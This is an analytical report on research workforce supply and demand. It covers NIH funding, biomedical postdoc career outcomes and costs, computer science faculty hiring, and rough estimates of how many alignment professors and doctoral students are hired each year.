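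The average age at which researchers get their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, put it at 43 in 2016. So it rose for decades before the freeze and then barely moved during the years when grants were hardest to win. The doubling did not cause this trend, but Freeman and Van Reenen criticize NIH for not using five years of plentiful money to help younger scientists become independent.

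### What caused the surplus

Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer who studies the scientific workforce, argued in *Science* in 2008 that the problem was structural. He wrote that research funding is "both erratic and subject to positive-feedback loops". New money pays for trainees, who later apply for grants of their own. Success rates then fall, and scientists ask Congress for more money. On this account, the doubling aggravated an existing problem in biomedicine.

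The earlier record supports Teitelbaum. The combined R01 success rate was only 23% in 1993, not much better than in 2006. The number of postdocs per tenured life scientist rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, mostly before the doubling began, and changed little during it.

The end of mandatory retirement also made tenure-track jobs harder to get, reducing the hiring of younger scientists by roughly 20% in a simulation by Ghaffarzadegan and Xu. Gomez Diaz cites a similar estimate for MIT, where ten more years of service per tenured professor would cut hiring by about a fifth. The growth in doctorates had a larger effect, since a 20% fall in openings lowers each graduate's chance of getting one by 20%, while a 41% rise in graduates lowers it by 29%.

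Retirement also cannot explain why so many more students enrolled. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Margaret Blume-Kohout and John Clack tested whether students look ahead to the job market they will enter when they graduate or respond to conditions when they apply. Economists call the second pattern a cobweb, in which each generation responds to a shortage that it will end by entering the job market.

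Blume-Kohout and Clack found evidence for the cobweb model. When biomedical scientists' wages rose by 1% relative to the alternatives, enrolment rose by about 3.4% in the same year. Each additional NIH-supported student was associated with roughly one additional new student. They found no sign that enrolment responded to wages or jobs six years later.

These results rest on eight yearly observations, so their exact sizes are very uncertain. The test for foresight is especially weak. Blume-Kohout and Clack used earlier changes in drug companies' research spending to isolate the effect of wages and jobs, but those changes predicted the later job market poorly, so the test could easily have missed a real but modest amount of foresight. The link between funding and student numbers is better supported. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite separate research from 2025 in which a 10% increase in public support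 for graduate training raised the number of doctorates by 8% or 9%.

If each funded place brings in about one extra student regardless of job prospects, funders of trainees cannot rely on applicants to stay away when a field has too few jobs.

Freeman and Van Reenen put most of the blame on speed. They treat scientists as a stock, like a company's machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K is the number of scientists at work, I is the number who enter in a year and δ is the share who leave each year. A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them a year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To grow to 2,000 in five equal annual steps, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth, but only 100 a year after that. Universities that have expanded to train 290 people a year will then produce 190 too many each year, and cutting admissions does not reduce the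 number of students already enrolled. If the field takes 20 years to double instead, it never needs more than about 148 entrants a year, and the drop to 100 is much easier to manage.

The same arithmetic applies to alignment. The organisations in McAleese's census were growing by roughly 25% a year. If their growth slowed to 10%, they would add 60% fewer posts a year, and fellowships that had set their intake by the earlier rate would be training far too many people.

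Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that fast growth wastes money, because building five laboratories at once disrupts a university more than five times as much as building one. They base this on studies of research spending in general and did not measure the costs at NIH. They concede that a sudden jump would cost less than gradual growth if most of the costs were fixed and irreversible. The point about entrants does not depend on this argument about costs.

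Gomez Diaz and colleagues combined many of these mechanisms in a simulation. More funding leads universities to recruit more researchers, who write more applications. As success rates fall, researchers apply more often and have less time for research. Disappointing results then increase the pressure for more funding. Frustrated researchers should eventually leave, which would reduce the number of applicants and restore balance, but American laboratories can replace them with recruits from abroad.

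The simulation shows how these effects could reinforce each other, but it is poor evidence about which mattered most, because its builders chose the mechanisms in advance and tuned the model to match history. The R01 figures are more informative on that question. Most of the growth in applications came from more people applying each year, and only a little from individuals submitting more applications within a year.

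The surplus of postdocs and the shortage of professorships would have existed even without the doubling, but the doubling added a large group of doctoral students whose training outlasted the budget growth that funded it. There was little sign of trouble up to 2003, because grant success rates were steady and the number of doctorates awarded had not yet risen.

### What the money bought

Congress wanted more medical research, but it is hard to show that the larger budget produced it. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising after 1999, but no faster than before. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the research budget rose. These measures are crude because they don't account for the quality of the papers, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the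 extra money.

Freeman and Van Reenen describe a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren that gives better evidence of cause and effect, because it compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed one. Winning only slightly increased how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. But many people who narrowly miss a grant win one on a later attempt, so the study probably understates what a laboratory would lose with no grant at all.

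Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs with those in other fields, using surveys from 1995, before the doubling, and from 2001 and 2003. The doubling appeared to lengthen the time biomedical postdocs had spent in their current job by about six months. The number of papers per person did not detectably change. Hur and colleagues conclude that professors used the money to keep experienced staff, and that postdocs used it to wait for a permanent post.

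The finding about waiting is plausible, and the effect was larger for American citizens, at about eight months. The finding about papers is less secure. The survey asked about publications over the previous five years, so people answering in 2001 counted papers from as early as 1996. It also covered only people with American doctorates, so it missed much of the foreign workforce that the doubling brought in. Green card holders published about 44% more, but that result comes from 492 people and was one of many comparisons.

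Even if each postdoc published no more than before, more postdocs would have produced more research in total. The research system also stayed larger after the growth ended, with NIH paying for 40% more grants in 2007 than in 1998. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ginther and Rosenbloom conclude that the doubling worsened employment conditions for postdocs and that the recent fall in postdoc numbers may reduce the amount of research.

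## Biomedical postdocs: who reaches a permanent post and what waiting costs

Biomedical postdocs in the United States once had good odds of becoming professors. In 1976, nearly 72% of recent biomedical postdocs held tenured or tenure-track posts, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. But delays were already common. In *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*, a 1981 National Research Council report cited by Ginther and Rosenbloom, nearly 30% of people with bioscience doctorates from 1972 said they had extended a postdoc because jobs were scarce.

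### The queue

Andalib, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2018), in *The Postdoc Queue*, treat postdocs as people standing in line for a professorship. New PhDs join the line. They leave it when a university gives them a tenure-track post or when they give up and take another job. If the line stays the same length, as many people leave each year as join:

new postdocs = tenure-track hires + (postdocs waiting × share who give up each year)

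The share of postdocs who reach the tenure track is the number hired each year divided by the number who start. The average wait is the number of postdocs waiting divided by the number who start each year. Suppose 1,000 postdocs are waiting, 250 start each year and universities hire 50. Then 20% reach the tenure track, the average wait is four years, and 200 people give up each year. If a funder pays for 50 more postdocs a year and universities still hire 50, the share falls to 17%, and eventually 250 people give up each year.

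Andalib and colleagues estimated these quantities from the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a US government survey that follows people with American doctorates through their careers. Their sample contained 3,652 postdocs surveyed in 2008, 2010 and 2013. They counted those who had moved from a postdoc to a tenure-track post within the past year, and inferred the number of new postdocs from how long ago current ones had graduated.

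Across all of science and engineering, 17% of postdocs reached the tenure track, and the average time spent as a postdoc was 2.9 years, counting those who never reached it. For biomedicine, the same method gives 31% and 3.6 years, so the often-quoted 17% understates biomedical postdocs' chances. Because biomedical postdocs are the largest group, the share in fields that the paper does not list separately, such as physics and chemistry, would have to be roughly 10% for the overall figure to be 17%, judging by the sample sizes.

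Postdocs who had already waited longer did not seem to be closer to the end of their wait. The data fit a curve on which a fourth-year postdoc has the same expected remaining wait as a newcomer.

Andalib and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that about 70% of postdocs want a professorship when they start. Counting only those postdocs would raise the chance of getting one from 17% to 24%. The same adjustment for biomedical postdocs gives 44%.

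### Ten years after the doctorate

*The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) uses the same survey to compare people who took a postdoc with people who went straight into a job. Its sample is 10,402 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1980 and 2010, in subfields where more than 60% of graduates take a postdoc. It leaves out other subfields because people there often take a postdoc only when they are unhappy with their job offers.

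About 80% of these graduates started in a postdoc, a share that barely changed in three decades, and they spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years in one. Ten years after the doctorate, 35% of the former postdocs worked in industry and 27% in tenured or tenure-track research. Only 7.6% of people in tenured or tenure-track research jobs had skipped the postdoc, and most of them had graduated before 1995.

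Among all biomedical PhDs, the share in tenured or tenure-track research after ten years stayed near 30% from 1990 to 2003, then fell to about 20% by 2005 and remained there through 2013. Kahn and Ginther link the fall to the end of the doubling of NIH's budget. The budget freeze that followed may explain why the share stayed low, but it probably does not explain the first drop. People who were ten years past their doctorate in 2005 had graduated in 1995. After a typical five-year postdoc, they would have been looking for faculty posts around 2000, when NIH's budget was still growing by about 15% a year.

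In *What's another year?*, Cheng (2023) doubts that a postdoc still helps people get onto the tenure track. Cheng reconstructed the careers of 135,599 science and engineering PhDs. Among those who graduated between 2000 and 2013, 18.4% of postdocs moved to a tenure-track job, compared with 21.8% of people who applied straight from graduate school.

This result is compatible with Kahn and Ginther's, because Cheng combines biomedicine with fields where a postdoc is less necessary and includes tenure-track jobs that involve little research. Among people who got a tenure-track job, 51% of former postdocs went to a university with very high research activity, compared with 30% of those who came directly from a doctorate. If those proportions hold for recent graduates, 9.4% of postdocs reach the tenure track at such a university, compared with 6.4% of those who skipped the postdoc.

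The placement rates differ partly because each study counts different people and jobs:

| Study | Postdocs counted | Job counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Ginther | Biomedical, doctorates 1980–2003 | Tenured or tenure-track research, ten years after the doctorate | 27.4% |
| Kahn and Ginther | Biomedical, doctorates 2001–2003 | Same | 21% |
| Andalib and colleagues | Biomedical, surveyed 2008–2013 | Any tenure-track post, directly from a postdoc | 31% |
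| Andalib and colleagues | All science and engineering, surveyed 2008–2013 | Same | 17% |
| Cheng | All science and engineering, doctorates 2000–2013 | Any tenure-track post, within two years of the last postdoc | 18.4% |

For research posts in biomedicine, the 21% figure is more reliable because Kahn and Ginther observed where people ended up. The 31% figure depends on an estimate of how many postdocs start each year, so an underestimate would inflate it.

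Cheng also offers a reason people keep waiting despite these odds. Most people in permanent jobs never switch to another type of employer, so somebody who leaves academic research is unlikely to return. Waiting another year as a postdoc keeps an academic career possible.

### What waiting costs

Kahn and Ginther found that in the first four years after the doctorate, people who began in a postdoc had a median starting salary of $44,724, compared with $73,662 for those who went straight into a job. Ten years after the doctorate, former postdocs still earned $12,002 a year less than similar people who had skipped the postdoc, and the gap remained statistically significant until the thirteenth year. All figures are in 2013 dollars.

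Over 15 years, former postdocs in industry earned $239,970 (21%) less in present value than people in industry who had skipped the postdoc. The loss was $161,142 in government and nonprofits and $128,297 in academic research off the tenure track, 17% in each case. Kahn and Ginther could not make the comparison for tenure-track professors, because almost all of them had done a postdoc. Roughly half of the industry loss came from low pay during the postdoc, which lasted about four years. The rest came from lower pay afterwards, when both groups held regular jobs in industry.

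Cheng's estimate covers all fields and a longer period. Each additional year as a postdoc reduced earnings by an average of $3,730 a year over the next thirty years, or about $112,000 in total, without discounting. This is presumably partly because the extra year delays every later pay rise by a year.

None of these comparisons is an experiment, and people who skip a postdoc might earn more because they are better at the work companies pay for. Kahn and Ginther reject this explanation. Postdocs in their data tended to come from higher-ranked departments and to have finished their doctorates faster. They also earned less than people who skipped a postdoc in academic research jobs off the tenure track, where a particular strength in academic research should have raised their pay.

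*Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2023) weakens that last argument. Using the same survey, Diethorn and Marschke found that former postdocs in academic research off the tenure track earned 16% more than colleagues without a postdoc. Kahn and Ginther had classified people by their sector ten years after the doctorate, whereas Diethorn and Marschke used each person's sector in each year. The difference matters because only 58% of the people who ever held a non-tenure-track research job held one at the ten-year mark. Both pairs found a large salary loss for former postdocs in industry, which Diethorn and Marschke put at 16% of annual salary.

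Diethorn and Marschke explain the pattern by the skills that people practise. In their model, a worker's salary depends on the worker's skill at each task and on how much the employer's sector values that task:

log salary = base for the sector + sum over tasks of (value of the task in that sector × skill at the task)

People start with some skill at each task and gain more by doing it. Suppose one graduate spends five years doing basic research in a university laboratory, while an equally able graduate develops products and manages projects at a company. If the first then joins the same company, both have five years of experience, but the former postdoc has had less practice at the tasks the company values most.

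The survey asks people what they do at work, so Diethorn and Marschke could test this. About three-quarters of postdocs reported basic research as their main task, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry did. How closely people's later tasks matched their earlier ones accounted for most of the variation in pay effects between sectors.

Diethorn and Marschke estimate that a postdoc makes a biomedical PhD 21 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track research job and, within industry, 12 points more likely to get a research position. They compare it to a lottery ticket whose price is lower earnings, both during the postdoc and afterwards. It may be a reasonable choice for someone who cares a great deal about research.

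The four career studies are not fully independent because they all use the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which omits people who trained abroad.

### What competitive awards do for their holders

NIH supports some postdocs directly, through an award called the F32. Applicants write their own research proposal and find a sponsor to supervise it. NIH reviewers score each application, so researchers can compare applicants who narrowly won the award with those who narrowly missed it.

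Jacob and Lefgren (2011) made this comparison, as they did for research grants, in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*. They used applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that winning the award led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that the method does not suit the F32 because NIH has no strict funding line. After reviewers score the applications, staff at each NIH institute weigh them against the institute's priorities. About one in eight applications received a decision that did not follow the ranking.

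Heggeness and colleagues instead matched award holders with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds, drawing on 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008. Before matching, 26.6% of award holders and 16.5% of unsuccessful applicants later won an NIH research grant. Among matched applicants, the award raised the chance of a later NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the chance of an R01 or equivalent by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Ginther and Rosenbloom give higher figures for this study, about 7 and 5 points, which may come from an alternative matching method that Heggeness and colleagues trusted less.

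Even the lower range may overstate the award's effect. If staff pass over a well-scored applicant for one they correctly judge more promising, matching on scores counts the chosen applicant's greater promise as an effect of the award. The result also depends on how the matching is done. In one version, which first trimmed the sample to make the groups more alike and then matched on the score alone, the effect was 1.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, the award most likely gives holders a modest benefit, since most versions showed one.

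Heggeness and colleagues suggest that NIH could fund more of these awards, but their results do not show that this would put more people into permanent research posts. In a hypothetical group of 100 postdocs competing for 20 professorships, 25 hold an award. Eight of them (32%) become professors, compared with 12 of the other 75 (16%). A funder might respond to this difference by doubling the number of awards. If universities create no new posts and award holders remain twice as likely to succeed, the rate falls to 27% for holders and 13% for everyone else, and 20 people still become professors.

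The outcome Heggeness and colleagues measured has the same limitation, because NIH can fund only as many R01s as its budget allows. An award may help NIH find and develop better researchers, which would be worth paying for, but it increases the number of independent researchers only if someone also funds more grants or posts.

Many unsuccessful applicants also find other support. During the doubling, new F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to 1,500 in 2002, probably because supervisors could pay more postdocs from their own grants. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) suggests that researchers who lose an NIH grant often shift to another funder. The comparisons therefore measure the advantage of an F32 over whatever unsuccessful applicants did next, which was often another postdoc.

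### Fewer postdocs, higher stipends

In the 2010s, postdoc numbers stopped rising and falling with NIH funding. The average R01 grant lost 14.5% of its real value between 2003 and 2013, yet the number of biomedical postdocs held steady after 2010. From 2017, the number of R01s awarded rose by 31%, but biomedical postdocs fell by 7%. Across all fields, American universities had 68,500 postdocs at their peak in 2019 and 65,850 in 2023.

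Advisers to NIH recommended higher stipends in 2012 and 2018, partly so that laboratories would hire fewer postdocs. In 2023, after the number of postdocs had fallen sharply, another NIH report recommended a stipend of $70,000 because of concern about a shortage. NIH raised the starting stipend on its own awards from $56,484 in 2023 to $62,652 in 2025.

Higher costs cannot explain much of the fall, because most of the cost increase came afterwards. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of postdocs on NIH grants fell by about 1,100, while the number of graduate students rose by 5,300. Ginther and Rosenbloom suggest that professors may have been saving money by hiring students. But Andalib and colleagues, using costs at MIT and Virginia Tech, estimate that an hour of research costs about $80 for a doctoral student, including tuition, and about $50 for a postdoc.

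Visas and the pandemic explain the dip better than the lasting decline. The number of postdocs on temporary visas fell between 2019 and 2021 but had rebounded by 2023. The number of American postdocs also began to fall in 2019 but had not recovered, even though universities were awarding more biomedical doctorates. This suggests that American graduates increasingly preferred other options. Ginther and Rosenbloom also conclude that by the late 2010s the supply of willing postdocs mattered more than demand, though they have no direct evidence on why individuals turned down postdoc positions.

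Federal policy has since put pressure on both the supply of postdocs and the demand for them. By July 2025 the Trump administration had terminated research grants worth between $6.9 billion and $8.2 billion, according to a Center for American Progress estimate that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite. Tighter immigration rules threaten the supply from abroad. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ginther and Rosenbloom think the United States has likely passed "peak postdoc".

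Having fewer postdocs would improve each one's chance of a professorship only if faculty hiring fell by less. Universities hire biomedical professors expecting them to win grants, so cuts that remove postdoc positions will probably remove some professorships too. If both fell by a fifth, the share of postdocs who become professors would not change. Changes in that share may also become harder to measure, because the government suspended the 2025 round of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients.

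### From postdocs to alignment fellows

An alignment fellow gives up far less pay than a postdoc does. The postdocs Kahn and Ginther studied earned about $2,400 a month less than they would have if they had gone straight into other jobs. At that rate, a three-month fellowship costs a fellow about $7,000, and a MATS fellowship with a 12-month extension costs about $36,000. But a fellow who turned down an engineering job at an AI company loses much more, and a student who would otherwise have had an unpaid summer loses nothing.

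Fellows' skills are also less likely to go unused. Many fellows work on projects that researchers at AI companies or safety organisations have proposed, so what they practise should be closer to what those employers need. The fit is imperfect, since some MATS alumni found that employers wanted three to five years of engineering experience.

Fellowships train newcomers faster than employers add posts, so some fellows will have to leave or keep waiting, however short the programme is. Fellows in a short programme can find this out sooner than biomedical postdocs do. They lose this advantage when they move from one fellowship to another and then to a series of six-month grants, because they can then spend as long in temporary research as a postdoc, often without an employer.

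Comparing MATS fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would run into the same problem as measuring the F32's benefits. Fellows who did better might have taken jobs that the other applicants would otherwise have got. To learn whether the programme had enlarged the field, MATS would also need to ask employers whether they would have left the posts empty without its fellows. Employers may often have filled junior posts anyway, since the organisations short of senior staff already turn fellows away.

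## Computer science departments: faculty hiring against doctorates and fellows

Alignment fellows who want a university career will mostly apply to computer science departments. Unlike in biomedicine, a shortage of professorships in computing does not leave thousands of people waiting in temporary posts, because new PhDs can usually find well-paid jobs outside the university. Departments also fail to fill many of the posts they advertise.

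The fullest data come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. The association invited 226 departments, and 141 replied, 133 American and 8 Canadian. They reported doctorates awarded in the 2024–25 academic year and new students in 2025–26. In its questionnaire, the *Taulbee Main Survey 2025*, the association asked for faculty numbers as of July 2025.

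Many departments answer the survey in some years and not in others, so the total number of professors can fall because several large departments dropped out, even when nobody has left a job. To avoid this, the association calculates trends from fixed cohorts of departments that answered the relevant questions every year from 2020 to 2025. The faculty cohort has 89 departments and the doctoral cohort has 63. The faculty cohort has almost the same mix of public and private universities as the full sample, but only 10% of its departments have 25 or fewer staff, compared with 16% of all respondents. Totals for a single year, such as the number of posts filled in 2025, include every department that answered.

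### Fewer professors, more doctorates

Every tenure-track rank shrank between 2024 and 2025, which had not happened in any earlier year of the cohort. The figures are in the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the survey's chapter on staff:

| Rank | 2020 | 2025 | Change since 2020 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 915 | 1,100 | +20.2% | −6.6% |
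| Associate professor | 724 | 908 | +25.4% | −1.1% |
| Full professor | 1,316 | 1,310 | −0.5% | −5.4% |

The three ranks together were about 12% larger than in 2020 and nearly 5% smaller than in 2024.

The one-year fall is hard to reconcile with other answers in the same survey. Responding departments filled 360 tenured and tenure-track posts in 2025 and lost 267 faculty of all kinds, so their numbers should have grown. Some of the new professors had probably not started by July. The Computing Research Association also gave departments formal definitions of each faculty role for the first time in 2025, and some departments may have reclassified people as a result. The growth since 2020 is too large for these problems to explain, but the size of the recent drop is uncertain.

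Over the same year, the number of new PhDs rose 14.4%, from 1,790 to 2,048, at the 98 departments that reported doctorates in both years. Most of these graduates came from the large cohorts that started in the early 2020s. But the Computing Research Association found that the number of new doctoral students fell 12.8%, from 3,419 to 2,982, at the 119 departments that reported it in both years.

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that applications to the doctoral cohort rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, when more than four-fifths came from international students. Across all respondents, departments made 5,955 offers and enrolled 3,140 new students. The fall in intake more likely reflects uncertain grant funding, visa problems or both than a shortage of applicants, though the survey cannot separate the effects of funding and visas.

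In 2025 the responding departments hired 303 assistant professors and awarded 2,198 doctorates, or about 14 hires for every 100 new PhDs. That is close to the 12 to 13% that Roy and colleagues calculated for computer science from earlier data. But about a third of the new assistant professors came from another university, presumably mostly from other faculty jobs. Without them, there were about nine hires per 100 new PhDs. Recent postdocs made up 38% of new assistant professors and people straight from a doctorate 17%, so a postdoc is now the more common route in computing too.

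Most of the others go into industry. Among PhDs from American departments whose first job was known, 61.7% went to companies and 32.2% stayed in academia, including as postdocs. Only 11 of the 1,515 were unemployed. Industry's share in the cohort fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, so there is no sign of a steady shift toward industry.

The share is probably higher for AI specialists. In the Fortune article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, Sternlicht (2025) cites an MIT figure of 70% for 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier. The category of "AI-relevant" doctorates seems loose. Sternlicht reports 4,854 of them for 2022, more than twice as many as all the computing doctorates in the 2025 survey, so the category must include a good deal of mathematics and computer science that has little to do with AI.

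### Why searches fail

Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts, or 78%. When the association asked why positions had stayed empty, departments most often answered that candidates had turned down the offer (45 of 98 responses, or 46%). In another 21 responses, departments reported that they had found nobody who met their hiring goals, and in 15 that the search was still under way. The responses cover every type of post, including teaching jobs and postdocs, so the proportions for assistant professors alone may differ.

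Refused offers do not show that AI companies are outbidding universities for these people, because the candidates may have gone to other universities. Suppose three departments each have one vacancy and all make an offer to the same person. If that person accepts one, the other two departments will report refusals. If their second choices have already accepted posts at other universities, two vacancies remain even though no one has gone into industry.

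Private universities seem to have this problem more often. They filled 70% of their assistant professor searches, compared with 82% at public universities, even though private computer science departments pay assistant professors about $18,000 more. This is probably because the richest departments compete for the same few candidates.

Departments also failed to fill posts before the current AI boom. Wills surveyed 176 institutions for *2018 Computer Science Tenure-Track Faculty Hiring Outcomes* and found that they had filled 269 of 363 posts, or 74%. In 2019, Wills found that only 56% of institutions had hired at least as many people as they wanted. Neither survey used the same sample as the Taulbee Survey, so the rise from 74% to 78% may not reflect a real change, but there is no evidence that departments fail to fill posts more often now than before ChatGPT.

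Few professors leave for industry once they have a post. Of the 267 departures in the 2025 survey, 105 were retirements and 101 were moves to another academic job. Only 20 (7.5%) were to jobs outside academia. The share is 12% if we exclude moves between universities, which don't reduce the total number of professors. That is still modest, but a department that loses its only alignment professor to an AI company can no longer supervise students in the subject.

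If universities had filled every assistant professorship they advertised, they would have hired 85 more people, an increase of 28%. If they had filled only the posts left empty because a candidate refused an offer, the increase would have been about 13%, assuming that assistant professorships went unfilled for the same reasons as posts overall. Better salaries might also persuade some of the PhDs who go straight into industry to apply, but they would be competing for the same 388 posts. The number of faculty posts therefore limits how many researchers departments can take. Candidates' outside options affect how close departments come to that limit and, probably more importantly, who accepts.

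### Pay and computing power

The median salary of an American assistant professor of computing was $131,032 in 2025, and new hires earned $128,000, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. These figures cover nine months. A new professor with summer funding at the same rate would earn about $171,000 a year.

Companies that build advanced AI can pay far more than universities. Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, told Sternlicht that PhDs in corporate research could make up to five times what professors earn. Sternlicht puts the average professor's salary at $155,000, so the upper end would be $775,000. A University of Chicago student with no professional experience left a doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

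Most employers pay far less than this. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey of 150 organisations, which expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average of $117,375 in 2026 and computer science PhDs only slightly more. Both figures were falling. A new assistant professor probably earns at least as much as a typical computing PhD in industry. However, many of the likely employers of alignment researchers are the companies that pay the most.

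A postdoc, the step before a professorship, is less attractive. The association reports that computing postdocs had a median nine-month salary of $66,504, equivalent to about $89,000 a year. MATS pays fellows on its extension at a rate of about $92,000 a year, so a fellow who already has a doctorate would not earn more by moving to a postdoc. The postdoc does last longer, and it is a better route to a professorship.

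Universities also have trouble matching companies and fellowships on computing power. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on a technical project, while the median assistant professor earns about $14,600 a month during the academic year. Giving four doctoral students the maximum MATS allowance would cost $768,000 a year, almost six times the professor's salary. Many alignment projects need much less, especially those that study small models or theory, but a professor who wants to run large experiments has to raise the money before taking on students for them.

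A joint appointment can ease both problems, because the researcher draws a company salary and still supervises students. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to allow this for some established academics. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that these appointments had become rarer as companies paid for full-time commitment, but other professors had noticed no change.

### Federal cuts and the 2026 hiring season

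The 2025 figures probably miss most of the effect of the Trump administration's cuts to research funding. Universities usually approve and advertise a post in the autumn before the new professor starts, so many of these searches began before the cuts. The survey also counts only searches that departments ran, so a hiring freeze that stopped a search from starting would not appear as a failure. In seven of the 98 responses about empty posts, departments said they were leaving a vacancy open for administrative reasons, which may include freezes.

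Job advertisements give a more recent picture. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has counted advertised tenure-track posts in computer science for more than a decade. For 2023, Wills (2022) found close to 1,000 at 437 institutions. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, found 865 at 423 institutions. For 2026, the job board Academic Jobs reports 588 at 311 institutions, which it describes as a 33% drop. It does not say how it reached this number, but the fall is too large to dismiss and fits other accounts of the market. The University of Chicago called the academic market for posts starting in 2025 "particularly challenging" while announcing that several of its graduates had found professorships.

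Departments that answered the Taulbee Survey were more optimistic. They expected to have 1,645 assistant professors the following year, up from 1,475, and 1,751 the year after. The survey was open until February 2026, so respondents knew about the cuts. But to grow by 170, departments would have to hire 170 assistant professors plus replacements for everyone promoted or lost in the meantime, and the advertisements suggest that they are not trying to hire that many.

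A fall in student numbers may restrict hiring as much as lost grants do, because tuition is a large part of the budgets that pay for faculty positions. Among departments that reported both years, the number of master's students fell by almost 25%, from 59,107 in 2024 to 44,363 in 2025. The Computing Research Association expects the drop to affect departments' income immediately, particularly where most new master's students come from abroad. It lists immigration problems, lower intake and the graduation of unusually large earlier classes as likely causes.

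AI is partly protected from cuts because companies fund some of the research and universities favour the subject when they choose which posts to keep. Johns Hopkins cut about 2,000 jobs after losing $800 million in federal money, but kept its plan to hire more than 100 professors in AI and data science. Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* reports that nearly half of the computer science posts advertised for 2026 are in AI-related fields.

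A university can also gain AI faculty without increasing its total faculty. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a database of publications at major computing conferences to estimate the number of professors in each area, counting anyone who worked in several areas as a fraction of a professor in each. The number in AI nearly doubled in a decade while the numbers in other areas changed little, and those in systems and theory fell between 2023 and 2024. Because the method classifies professors by what they publish, the growth in AI includes people who already had permanent posts and moved into the field.

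### How many of the posts are in alignment

No survey counts professorships in alignment, but the share of papers on AI safety, which *Whose Safety?* put at 6.4% in 2025, allows a rough estimate. If the same share of the 303 new assistant professors and 3,140 new doctoral students worked on safety, there would be about 19 professors and about 200 students.

The result depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* examined main-track papers at ten conferences, four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and classed a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, with work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate category. A second model agreed with the first on 85% of the final decisions about which papers belonged in the study, though chance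 would produce much of that agreement.

This definition excludes most research on robustness but includes interpretability, the study of how models work internally, even when it uses only toy models. Interpretability and related work made up about a third of the safety papers in 2025. Control, deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025, or 1.3%.

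*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability, and classed 2,874 of 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 (2.8%) as purely about safety. *Whose Safety?* found a similar 3.1% over the same six years, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies chose largely different papers. *Whose Safety?* also examined 1,882 of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* labelled as safety, and put only 27% of them in its own safety class. The 2.8% figure is also less suitable for estimating current hiring, because it averages over years when the subject was much smaller and leaves out the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences.

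A more serious flaw in the simple calculation is that it applies the 6.4%, a share of research at AI conferences, to all computer science hires, though departments also hire people in databases, networks, graphics and many other subjects. If half of new posts are in AI, roughly the proportion in the 2026 advertisements, only about 10 of the 303 would be in safety. On the other hand, the survey totals leave out the 85 invited departments that did not answer. Scaling up from 141 departments to 226 raises every total by 60%, which is somewhat too much if larger departments are more likely to reply.

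| Assumption | New alignment professors a year | New alignment doctoral students a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is 6.4% of all computing, responding departments only | 19 | 200 |
| Safety is 6.4% of AI, and AI is half of computing | 10 | 100 |
| Same, scaled up to all 226 departments | 16 | 160 |
| Same, but safety grows to 10% of AI | 24 | 250 |
| Same, but safety is 2.8% of AI | 7 | 70 |
| Safety is 6.4% of all computing, scaled up to all 226 departments | 31 | 320 |

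The best single estimate is about 16 professors and 160 doctoral students a year. The advertisements offer a partial check on the first number. If departments fill 78% of the 588 posts advertised for 2026, with half of those hires in AI and 6.4% of the AI hires in safety, they will hire about 15 alignment professors.

These figures assume that departments hire in proportion to what researchers publish. They may hire fewer people in safety, because AI companies write some of the papers. They may also hire more, because a new hire may stay for 30 years and departments will look for a growing subject. Safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and then to 6.4%. A stricter definition of alignment would lower the estimate. Leaving out interpretability reduces it from 16 posts to about 11, and counting only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk reduces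 it to about one post every five years.

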